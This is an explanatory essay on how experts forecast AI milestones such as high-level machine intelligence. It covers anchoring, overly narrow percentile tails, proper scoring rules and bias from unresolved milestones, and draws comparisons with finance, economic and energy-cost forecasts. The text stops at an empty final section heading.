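# Anchoring and too-narrow tails in expert forecasts of AI milestones

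## What does it mean to forecast an AI milestone in percentiles?

An AI milestone is a level of ability that AI systems have not yet reached, described clearly enough to forecast, such as winning a given mathematics contest or doing every job that people now do. Researchers have asked experts for such forecasts for more than a decade. Because nobody can know the exact date, they usually ask for several dates, each with its own probability. For example, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that their median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a one in two chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

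Each percentile in a forecast of an AI milestone is a date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a stated chance of being reached. The distance between a low percentile and a high one shows how unsure the forecaster thinks she is. Psychologists have long suspected that this distance is too small because people settle on a best guess and then move too little away from it. People's ranges may well be too narrow for other reasons, and the evidence that they are too narrow is much stronger than the evidence for this particular cause.

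### One forecaster and three dates

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of AI researchers run by the research group AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If a forecaster gives 2028 as her 10th percentile for HLMI, 2032 as her 50th and 2045 as her 90th, she thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of existing by 2028, a 50% chance by 2032 and a 90% chance by 2045.

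If T is the year of arrival and F(t) is the probability that T is no later than t, her three answers are F(2028) = 0.10, F(2032) = 0.50 and F(2045) = 0.90. The graph of F is the cumulative probability curve. It never falls, because a milestone that has arrived by 2032 has also arrived by 2045. Each percentile is the year in which the curve reaches the corresponding probability.

The rise in her curve between two years is the chance she gives HLMI of arriving between them. Her curve rises from 10% in 2028 to 90% in 2045, so those seventeen years are her 80% interval. The tails outside it are a 10% chance that HLMI arrives before 2028, which is very soon as of late 2026, and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2045, with no limit on how long after.

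Her interval is lopsided, with four years below the median and thirteen above. Most AI forecasts have this shape because the date can't be earlier than today but has no upper limit. Her cumulative probability rises by an average of ten percentage points a year between 2028 and 2032, and by about three a year between 2032 and 2045.

This is also why "her best guess" is ambiguous. Many curves fit her three points. One of them, a log-normal curve starting in 2026, has its most likely year at about 2029, its median at 2032 and its mean at about 2035. She could give any of the three as a point estimate, or single best guess, without changing her forecast. On that curve, HLMI has only an 18% chance of arriving by its most likely date.

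The mean is the least stable of them. If the last 10% of her probability, which falls after 2045, has an average date of 2055, moving that average to 2105 makes the mean five years later but leaves her three stated percentiles unchanged.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a real forecast with the same spread. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord objects to quoting the median alone because almost everyone would hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years".

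### A milestone that may never arrive

The invented forecaster's curve need not climb towards 100%, as it has so far, because the milestone might never be reached. Governments might ban the research for good, a war might end it, or machines might never manage *every* task, which is a severe requirement. If she gives "never" a probability of 15%, her curve levels off at 85% and doesn't reach 90% in any year, so she has no 90th percentile to report.

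The table keeps her original curve for the worlds in which HLMI does arrive and adds some chance that it does not.

| Chance of "never" | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2028 | 2032 | 2045 |
| 5% | 2028 | 2032 | 2052 |
| 15% | 2028 | 2033 | none |

As the chance of "never" rises, the early dates barely change, but the late one moves by seven years and then ceases to exist. So a forecaster who forgets about "never", or who assumes without saying so that the milestone will happen, can give a sound median and a badly wrong upper tail. Even a tiny chance of "never" leaves the forecast with no finite mean.

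It is also hard to say exactly when the milestone has been reached. Ord compares general AI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it plainly from below, but once they are in the mist, they cannot agree on when they entered it. Some of the spread in a forecaster's dates may therefore come from doubt about what would count as general AI, rather than doubt about how fast the technology will advance.

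### Asking for years and asking for probabilities

Researchers can get points on the curve in two ways. They can give forecasters a probability and ask for the year (a fixed-probability question), as in "By what year will there be a 10% chance of HLMI?", or give them a year and ask for the probability (a fixed-year question), as in "How likely is HLMI by 2036?"

Surveys of AI researchers have used both kinds of question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed 289 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences. Some were asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others were asked in how many years it would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2060. The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also asked half the respondents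 one type of question and half the other. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's three pairs of year and probability.

The choice between fixed-year and fixed-probability questions would make no difference to an ideally consistent person. Asked for the chance of HLMI by 2028, 2032 and 2045, the invented forecaster ought to answer 10%, 50% and 90%. But whoever writes a fixed-year question has to pick the years before knowing where her curve lies. The smooth curve above gives about 72%, 91% and 99% at 10, 20 and 50 years from 2026. All three years fall after her median, so her answers would leave us guessing about her lower tail. Fixed-probability questions cover both tails by design, but they handle "never" poorly because they require a year from someone who may not have one.

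People are not ideally consistent, either.

### The best guess as an anchor

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, gave the classic account of how a starting number can distort an estimate. They spun a wheel of fortune to give subjects an irrelevant number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% among those who started from 10 and 45% among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

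Tversky and Kahneman called this anchoring. They proposed that people start from an initial value, adjust, and stop too soon. Other psychologists have disputed whether people adjust at all in experiments of this kind. The question used in the experiment was also ambiguous, since it can be read as asking what share of African countries belong to the UN. A teacher commenting on *Anchoring and Adjustment*, a popular retelling, reports that the demonstration still works in class with a clearer question, though with smaller effects.

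The number on the wheel is a supplied anchor, meaning one that comes from outside. A forecaster who has just read that a survey's median is 2060 also has a supplied anchor. But people can also make their own. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few terms and adjusted the result upward, so each student's partial result served as the anchor.

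Tversky and Kahneman argued that it is natural to choose a 90th percentile by adjusting one's best estimate upwards, and a 10th by adjusting it downwards. If both adjustments are too small, the interval between the percentiles is too narrow. They held that the narrow intervals other researchers had found were "attributable, in part at least, to anchoring".

In this account, the invented forecaster starts at 2032 and asks herself how late HLMI could be. She stops at 2038 because it feels late enough, and in the other direction she stops at 2030. Her median is still 2032, but her 80% interval is now eight years wide instead of seventeen. On a curve of the same family as before, the chance of a date after 2045 drops from 10% to less than 3%, and the chance of arrival by 2028 drops to zero.

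This explanation is plausible, but the wheel experiment shows only that a supplied anchor can shift a single estimate. Testing whether a self-generated anchor narrows the spread between percentiles would require an experiment in which some people state a best guess first and others do not.

Tversky and Kahneman called the two question types "formally equivalent" but inferred that anchoring could affect them differently. Someone answering a fixed-year question may start from the year in the question or from even odds, instead of from her best date. If she adjusts too little from even odds, her probabilities will be too close to 50%. Anchoring would then make the same person look overconfident when she gives percentiles and underconfident when she gives probabilities for fixed years.

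### Why the tails matter to planners

In *Broad Timelines*, published on 19 March 2026, Ord discusses "timelines", or forecasts of when AI will transform the world. He argues that most people should have a broad distribution rather than short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree so much that a narrow range would treat some of one's peers as very unlikely to be right. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

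Ord argues that planning around a single number leaves out outcomes that matter. In Kokotajlo's distribution, the probability of arrival is 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Someone who plans only for the next term, because it is the likeliest, has no hedge against an early arrival and makes no use of the extra time a late one would allow. Ord illustrates the value of that time with a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. An author who planned only for the most likely year might never start it.

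Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in the comments that he agreed with the apparent thesis but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He puts perhaps 25% on full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. His main argument, however, is that work on short timelines has more leverage, because fewer people are preparing for an early arrival, an early arrival is riskier, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over to long ones better than the reverse.

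Not everyone accepts that leverage argument. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, separates the probability of each timeline from how much good a given strategy would do if that timeline came true. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney finds the case for short timelines a little stronger. He suggests planning around one's 30th percentile, a rule he calls very simplistic. For the invented forecaster, that would be about 2030.

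Greenblatt and Ord disagree about how much each part of the distribution should count, but both answers depend on accurate tail probabilities. Suppose an hour of a researcher's work does three times as much good if HLMI arrives by 2028 than if it arrives later. If she gives that outcome a 10% probability, it accounts for a quarter of the expected value of her work. If anchoring has lowered her estimate from 10% to 2%, the share is about 6%, and she would sensibly ignore it.

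Greenblatt says in a footnote that the probabilities he states are close to his own view before he defers to anyone else. When he takes other people's opinions into account, his distribution gets a bit wider and its median later. Two forecasters with the same beliefs could therefore publish different tails because one has already adjusted for the other's view.

### Dates and catastrophes

A forecast date for HLMI and a probability of AI catastrophe have different forms, though people often quote them together. If the invented forecaster puts 5% on a catastrophe by 2100, she has given one probability for one yes-or-no event, so her answer has no 80% interval and no tails that could be too narrow. At most, it is one point on a separate cumulative curve for the date of a catastrophe that may well never happen.

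Confusion creeps in when a survey reports, say, a median of 5% and a 90th percentile of 30% for catastrophe. Those figures describe the spread of answers *between* people. They do not show how unsure any one respondent is. (Müller and Bostrom's 2075 mixes the levels in another way: each respondent gave a 90% date, and 2075 is the median of those dates.)

Anchoring would also distort forecasts differently here. A forecaster who anchors on her best guess of 2032 adjusts too little and puts her 90th percentile earlier than the 2045 it should be, which makes her look too sure. If she instead started from even odds and adjusted too little, she would give too high a probability to something that should get 1%.

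## How can one tell that the tails are too narrow?

A single outcome is weak evidence that a forecaster's tails are too narrow. If the invented forecaster's 80% interval for HLMI runs from 2028 to 2045 and HLMI arrives in 2050, her tails may have been too narrow, or they may have been wide enough and HLMI happened to arrive after 2045, which she gave a 10% chance. Telling which is true requires a set of forecasts with known outcomes. The hit rate is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and it should be close to 80% for calibrated 80% intervals.

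A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals may contain more or less than 80% of the outcomes, because luck plays a part. In ten unrelated forecasts, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer outcomes fall inside the intervals, and a 3% chance that five or fewer do.

### Misses on one side and misses on both

A low hit rate doesn't prove that intervals are too narrow, because an interval of the right width in the wrong place will also miss. The table shows where the outcomes fall for three forecasters, assuming a bell curve.

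| Forecaster | Before the 10th percentile | Inside the interval | After the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Right centre, half the proper width | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Right width, all dates too early by about half that width | 0% | 48% | 52% |

Misses in each tail need to be counted separately, because a forecaster whose intervals are too narrow can have the same hit rate as one whose dates are too early. More misses than expected in both tails suggest that the intervals are too narrow and should be widened. An excess in only one tail usually suggests that the intervals are too early or too late and should be moved.

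When a forecaster has more misses than expected and the extra ones are all late, her dates are usually all too early, but she may instead have a sound median and an upper tail that is too short. If only the tail is wrong, half of the outcomes come after her median, compared with about nine in ten for the forecaster whose dates are all too early.

With more percentiles, one can plot how many outcomes fell into each tenth of their forecast distributions, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. The chart is roughly flat if the forecasts are calibrated, U-shaped if they are too narrow, and piled up at one end if they are consistently too high or too low. Intervals can also be too wide. When Bracher and colleagues checked two statistical models of the 2016/17 flu season, the models' 80% intervals contained 88% and 100% of the outcomes.

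These counts don't identify a cause. Anchoring on a best guess would produce too many misses in both tails, but so would any other habit that makes people's ranges too narrow, and inconsistency alone can lower the hit rate.

### Noise that looks like overprecision

People can look overconfident merely because the widths of their intervals vary, as Soll and Klayman (2004) showed in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. Suppose that what someone knows about a historical date justifies an 80% interval from 1800 to 1840, but she sometimes sets it at 1805 to 1835 and sometimes at 1795 to 1845. Her intervals have the right width on average, but the short one has a 66% chance of containing the truth and the long one has 89%, which averages to about 78%. The average falls below 80% because the years she cuts off are nearer the centre than the years she adds, and so are more likely to include the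 true date.

Errors of position work the same way. If she places an otherwise correct interval five years too late, she loses about two percentage points of coverage on it, and if she places the next one five years too early, she loses about two points on that one as well.

This effect is small. Her interval widths vary by a quarter in each direction, and if they varied by a half, her hit rate would still be 71%. But a 71% hit rate looks like a bias towards narrow intervals, even though she has no such bias.

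Soll and Klayman address this problem by comparing average errors instead of counting hits. Each interval implies how far the forecaster expects her median to be from the truth, which on a bell curve is about 0.31 times the width of the 80% interval. The correct forty-year interval implies an average error of 12.5 years. The thirty-year and fifty-year intervals imply 9.3 and 15.6 years, which also average to about 12.5, so the noise in her widths cancels out.

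One then divides the average error that a forecaster's intervals imply by the observed average error of her medians. If these are 12.5 and 25 years, the ratio is 0.5, and her intervals should be about twice as wide. Soll and Klayman concluded from their experiments that variation in width contributes to overconfidence, but that the main cause is intervals that are systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be.

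The ratio also has weaknesses. A shifted median raises the observed error, so one still has to check which side the misses fall on. A single very large error can dominate the average, and a milestone that nobody has reached yet has no observed error.

### Scores that reward honest percentiles

A forecaster giving 80% intervals could also get exactly the right hit rate by cheating. If she gives an interval of a thousand years on four questions out of five and an interval of one day on the fifth, her hit rate will be 80% even though her forecasts are worthless.

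A better forecaster can look worse on calibration. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the rest about 0.5% each, and one of the five wins. Her 10% forecasts came true 20% of the time, so her calibration is worse, though her forecast was clearly more useful.

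Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the goal as making forecasts as sharp, or concentrated, as possible, subject to calibration. For this they use proper scoring rules, under which a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting anything other than what she believes. They treat scores as rewards, so higher is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), most recent work treats them as losses. The formulas below also use losses, so lower is better.

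The pinball loss scores one percentile. Let p be the probability, q the year that the forecaster reports for it, and y the year in which the milestone arrives. Her loss is

- p × (y − q) if the milestone arrives after q,
- (1 − p) × (q − y) if it arrives in or before q.

The invented forecaster's 90th percentile is 2045. If HLMI arrives in 2040, her loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If it arrives in 2055, her loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. At the 90th percentile, each year that HLMI arrives after the forecast date adds nine times as much to the loss as each year it arrives before.

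That imbalance gives her a reason to report her true percentile. Suppose she reports 2038 instead. The smooth curve fitted to her forecast gives HLMI roughly an 80% chance of arriving by then. Moving her answer one year later has an 80% chance of adding 0.1 to her loss and a 20% chance of subtracting 0.9. On average, the move adds 0.08 and subtracts 0.18, so she should make it. The same reasoning holds at every date. A small move later changes her expected loss by F(q) − p for each year moved, where F(q) is the probability she gives to arrival by q. This change is negative before her true percentile and positive after it, so her expected loss is smallest where F(q) = p. At the 50th percentile, early and late errors are penalised equally, so the loss is proportional to the absolute error. Strimmer Lab's *Evaluation* gives the result that the median minimises the expected value of this loss.

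The interval score judges both ends of an interval at once. Let L and U be the lower and upper ends and α the probability outside the interval:

score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (number of years by which the outcome misses the interval)

For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so the penalty is ten points for each year the outcome falls outside the interval and one point for each year of the interval's width. The table shows the scores for the forecaster's honest interval and for the one she might give if she anchored on 2032.

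| HLMI arrives in | Honest interval, 2028–2045 | Anchored interval, 2030–2038 |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 17 | 8 |
| 2040 | 17 | 28 |
| 2048 | 47 | 108 |

If HLMI arrives in 2035, the narrow interval scores better, so a single good score doesn't prove that a forecaster's tails are wide enough. Averaged over her own smooth curve, however, the honest interval scores about 29 and the narrow one about 35, where lower is better. The score is ten times the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, so it rewards honesty just as those losses do. Bracher and colleagues also split the average score into width, penalties for early misses and penalties for late ones, which shows whether a forecaster scored badly because her intervals were too wide, shifted or too narrow.

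These formulas require an interval that runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Asking "Give a range that you are 80% sure contains the date" doesn't guarantee that interval, because many ranges fit the request. Someone whose forecast has a long tail of late dates might give the shortest such range, which would end before her 90th percentile. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for most practical purposes, no scoring rule makes the shortest interval the best answer. Such rules do exist for intervals with equal tails.

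### Milestones that nobody has reached yet

All these methods assume that one knows the outcome. With dates, the outcomes that one knows first are the early ones.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated milestones a 10th percentile two years away, a median ten years away and a 90th percentile thirty years away. After two years, developers have reached about ten milestones, every one of them at or before its 10th percentile. Judged by those ten alone, her hit rate is about zero and all her misses are early, so she seems to have expected progress far too late even though her forecasts were well calibrated.

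| Years since the forecast | Milestones reached | Reached inside the interval | Hit rate among those reached | Number her forecasts implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 80% | 50 |
| 30 | 90 | 80 | 89% | 90 |

The hit rate among settled cases is far too low at first, happens to be right after ten years, and after thirty is high enough to suggest that her intervals are too wide.

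The correct check counts every milestone, reached or not. One adds up the probabilities that the forecasts gave to arrival by today and compares the total with the number of milestones reached. Suppose a forecaster gave each of 100 milestones a 10% chance of arriving within two years. The total is 10, so her forecasts match the outcome if developers reach ten in that time. If they reach thirty, her early tail was too thin. The check also works when some milestones never arrive, as long as her percentiles include that possibility, because those milestones stay in the count as unreached.

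Comparing forecasts with outcomes can't test a percentile whose date is still in the future. Suppose a forecaster's 10th percentiles for a set of milestones are two years away and her 90th percentiles are thirty years away. After two years, her 10th percentiles can be checked, but her 90th percentiles can't be checked for another twenty-eight. A record of recent AI forecasts can therefore show that early tails are too thin long before it can show that late tails are.

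Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, names and measures this bias. He simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each one happening by its deadline. When he included only settled events, her forecasts always looked too low until the last deadline had passed. He then looked at 2,018 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Only 35 had settled before a deadline that was still to come, but including them raised the frequency of "yes", given the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

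Lehmann's remedy for fixed-year questions is to leave out every question whose deadline is still in the future, even if the answer is already yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend the same rule for testing AI systems as forecasters. One test set of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The answer had to be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2036. Lehmann prefers to collect forecasts over the whole range of dates, because these always include the probability of arrival by today. A set of percentiles provides part of this information.

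When forecasts were made at different times, each should count towards the test of a percentile only once that percentile's date has passed, whether or not anyone has reached the milestone. Statisticians who study survival times also have unsettled cases, since many of their patients are still alive. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) checks each percentile separately and drops unsettled cases from any percentile dated after the last observation. For AI milestones, one has to drop the settled cases from those percentiles too. Otherwise, in the example above, a check of the medians after two years would discard the 90 unreached milestones and keep the ten early ones, which would bring back the bias.

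Another approach is to keep the unsettled cases and guess where they will fall. Haider and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, spread each one evenly over the part of its forecast distribution that is still open. They acknowledge that with enough very early unsettled cases, any forecast passes. Here, after two years, ten milestones fall in the first tenth of the distribution, and spreading the 90 unreached ones evenly adds ten to each of the other nine tenths. The chart would be flat even if the 90th percentiles should have been sixty years away instead of thirty.

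A proper score is also possible. It adds up, for each year up to today, the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and the outcome by then (0 before arrival, 1 afterwards). If a milestone is still unreached after two years, a forecaster who gave it 4% by the first year and 10% by the second loses about 0.01, while one who gave it 20% and 50% loses 0.29. Avati and colleagues' score works much like this for milestones not yet reached, but for those already reached it also counts years after today, which again favours forecasts that expect early arrival.

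Different checks on the same forecasts can lead to opposite conclusions. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Charles Dillon looked at 41 date questions about AI. Seven had settled, six of them earlier than forecast. But forecasters had given eleven of the 41 at least a 25% chance of settling by then, and their probabilities implied that at least six of those eleven would. Only four did. Dillon distrusted the first result because questions that settle soon are more likely to have settled early. He was also hesitant about the second, because the sample was small and one of the other seven questions perhaps should have settled.

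### Many milestones, few tests

The 100 milestones in the example were unrelated, but most AI milestones are related. A gold medal in a mathematics contest, a useful coding assistant and a top score on a science exam may all depend on the same chips and training methods.

Suppose twenty milestones will all arrive before a calibrated forecaster's 10th percentile dates if one training method keeps improving, and none will otherwise. If the method has a 10% chance of continuing to improve, there is a 10% chance that all twenty milestones arrive early and make her tails look far too narrow. With twenty unrelated milestones, that result would be practically impossible for a calibrated forecaster. Here all twenty outcomes depend on the same event, so they provide only one test of her calibration.

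Outcomes of real milestones are usually partly correlated. If every pair of n outcomes has the same correlation r, their hit rate is about as reliable as one based on n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent outcomes. With fifty milestones and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Adding more milestones of the same kind hardly helps, because the number cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. For calibrated 80% intervals, the standard error of the hit rate is then about 22 percentage points, compared with 6 for fifty independent milestones. A hit rate of 60% is therefore very weak evidence of miscalibration, although it would be strong evidence if the milestones were independent.

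More forecasters don't solve the problem either. A thousand people who forecast the same milestone still have only one outcome between them.

Correlation also makes it harder to tell a shift from a narrow interval. If every milestone in one batch arrives early, the forecasters may systematically underestimate the pace of progress, or their medians may have been reasonable but their intervals too narrow to allow for a surprise that affected every milestone. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with a new forecasting date for each. The forecasts are probably shifted if the misses are early in every period, whereas a mix of early and late periods suggests that the intervals are probably too narrow.

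## How narrow are intervals in other fields, and what might explain it?

The best evidence that people's intervals are too narrow comes from outside AI, where far more outcomes are known. Psychologists have mostly asked students about facts they didn't know, while economists and energy researchers have checked old expert forecasts against events. Both groups usually find that intervals are much too narrow, but the size of the error varies a great deal, and in some cases the intervals are about right or too wide.

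### Students guessing at facts

Alpert and Raiffa (1982) taught their subjects how to give percentiles and asked them about ten quantities, such as US egg production in 1965. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) reports that only about 33% of the subjects' 50% intervals contained the true value. After Alpert and Raiffa told some subjects how overconfident people typically are and begged them to spread their outer percentiles, the hit rate rose to 43%.

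In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the 10th and 90th percentiles of quantities such as the future value of the Dow Jones share index. Events that these subjects gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. Block and Harper calculate that the subjects' 80% intervals contained the true value only 52% of the time.

Tversky and Kahneman then showed the group's median answers to other subjects and asked for the odds that each value was above the true one. On average, these subjects gave a probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. The people who chose the values themselves had treated the same events as having a 10% chance.

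The errors are larger at higher confidence levels. *Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites Klayman and colleagues (1999), among others, for the finding that 90% intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time.

If width is the only thing wrong with a set of intervals, their hit rate shows how narrow they are. The table gives this narrowness for different hit rates, assuming a bell curve.

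| Study | Stated probability | Hit rate | Width as a share of the proper width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa | 50% | 33% | 63% |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 80% | 52% | 55% |
| Klayman and colleagues | 90% | under 50% | under 41% |

The shortfall seems to grow towards the tails, although the three studies used different questions and aren't strictly comparable. Budescu and Du (2007) compared confidence levels within a single study and found that subjects' 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals about right, and their 50% intervals too wide. The 50% result is the opposite of Alpert and Raiffa's, so people don't shrink every interval by a fixed proportion.

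How well people know the subject also matters. Block and Harper asked 100 psychology students for 50% intervals. Half of the students estimated familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel or the height of a soft-drink can, and half estimated unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore. Without any warning about overconfidence, students gave intervals that contained the true value for 49% of the familiar quantities, very close to the ideal 50%, and 29% of the unfamiliar ones.

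The students did realise that they knew less about Singapore. On the unfamiliar questions, the upper end of their intervals was typically 3.6 times the lower end, compared with 1.7 times on the familiar ones. But the midpoints of their intervals were also further from the true values, off by a factor of 6.5 instead of 3.3, and the extra width didn't make up for the larger error. A printed warning not to be too confident raised the hit rate on unfamiliar quantities only to 38%.

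### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Finance chiefs have to think about markets and risk as part of their job, so their forecasts may be a fairer test than answers to trivia questions. From June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked senior finance executives every quarter what the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would return over the next year. The form had blanks for three figures: the return the executive expected, a low return that the actual one had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high return that it had a one in ten chance of exceeding.

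Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, checked more than 13,300 of these forecasts. The 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36.3% of the time. The return was below the forecast's 10th percentile in 30.5% of cases and above its 90th in 33.2%.

Misses on both sides suggest that the intervals were too narrow, as does a comparison with historical returns. The average interval was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of one-year returns between 1950 and 2011 was 42.2 points. On a bell curve, a 36% hit rate for 80% intervals means they are about 37% as wide as they should be, which would make the proper width about 39 points, close to the historical range.

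The sample is effectively smaller than it looks, because all the executives were forecasting the same 40 overlapping one-year returns. In the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006, for example, the hit rate was 59% and nearly all the misses were above the 90th percentile. Those years alone would suggest that the executives were too pessimistic. Ben-David and colleagues allow for the overlap and get a standard error of 7.8 percentage points for the full sample. The gap between 36% and 80% is more than five times as large.

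They also checked whether poor arithmetic explained the executives' narrow intervals. In one survey they asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. The answer is 20, and 54% of respondents came within a year of it. The size of a respondent's error was not significantly related to how narrow their intervals were.

Experience helps forecasters a little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) tracked individual finance chiefs who made repeated forecasts over 12 years. They widened their intervals after a miss, but as a group their intervals remained far too narrow, even though their central forecasts had no systematic bias.

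### Economists forecasting the economy

The Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, has collected economists' predictions since 1968. The organisers list ranges, such as growth of 1 to 2% or of 2 to 3%, and the economists divide their probability among them instead of giving percentiles.

Campbell and Moore (2024) analysed 16,559 of these forecasts in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*. The economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Optimism about the economy doesn't seem to explain this overconfidence, because Campbell and Moore found little optimistic bias, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University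 of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

Marco Del Negro, an economist at the New York Fed, and his co-authors report a more mixed result from the same survey in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). They divided the squared error of each growth and inflation forecast from 1982 to 2022 by the variance that the forecaster's own probabilities implied. This ratio averages one for calibrated forecasters, but it was between two and four for forecasts between one and two years ahead. Since the ratio compares squares, the forecasters' distributions should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide. On a bell curve, 80% intervals that narrow would contain the outcome 48% to 64% of the time.

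For forecasts less than a year ahead, the ratio was below one, so the economists were, if anything, too cautious. The estimates are also rough. For growth, the ratio is clearly above one only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead, and for inflation the margin of error always includes one.

It isn't clear how to reconcile this with Campbell and Moore's very large gap. Some of the difference may come from method, because Del Negro and his co-authors measure the size of the errors instead of counting hits. To do this, they first have to fit a smooth distribution to each economist's answers, and they report that the choice of distribution makes a big difference for the longer forecasts. At most, we can safely conclude from the survey that economists are overconfident about growth well over a year ahead.

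Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) reviewed published measurements of physical constants, including the speed of light, and found that physicists, too, had often understated their uncertainty. But forecasters in a three-year geopolitical tournament, in which thousands of people gave probabilities for hundreds of events, were overconfident by only about three percentage points.

### The cost of energy technologies

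Forecasts of energy technology costs are probably the closest parallel to AI forecasts for which outcomes are known. Both require judging how fast a technology will improve, whereas stock returns and economic growth go up and down. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) says that retrospective reviews find many expert forecasts of this kind "seriously overconfident", with the actual values too often outside the forecast ranges.

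*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) tests past forecasts of the cost of six energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from experts and others from two simple statistical models: Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total deployment doubles, and Moore's law, under which it falls by a fixed percentage each year. The models' ranges contained the actual costs much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were also closer.

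Experts and models both underestimated progress in almost every technology, which Meng and colleagues attribute to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. The six technologies therefore provide far fewer than six independent tests, and the forecast ranges may have been wide enough but centered on too little progress. The comparison between experts and models is more informative, because the same unexpected changes affected both. In the forecasts Meng and colleagues produced for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

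Wind power is an extreme case. In 2015, researchers at Berkeley Lab asked experts for a cost estimate low enough that it had only a 10% chance of being too high. *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* reports that actual costs had fallen below even those estimates by 2019–20. In the preceding five years, each doubling of onshore wind deployment had cut costs by 35% to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. In a new survey in 2020, experts' cost forecasts for 2050 were about 50% lower than in 2015.

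For an AI milestone, the equivalent would be arrival before the 10th percentile. The wind experts' tails were clearly too narrow to allow for a change in the rate of progress. AI forecasters may not err in the same direction, since costs in another decade or industry might have fallen more slowly than experts expected.

Forecasters often can't replace expert judgement with trend extrapolation. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a CMCC press release about the work of Meng and colleagues, says that expert judgement is often the only source for emerging technologies because nobody has collected the data yet. These are also the technologies on which experts do worst when they estimate costs directly, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*.

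The width of experts' ranges also depends on how researchers survey them. In *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini combined 16 energy surveys covering 169 experts and found that experts gave wider ranges in face-to-face interviews than online or by mail. So at least some of the narrowness must come from how people answer, not only from what they believe about the technology.

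### Why are the intervals so narrow?

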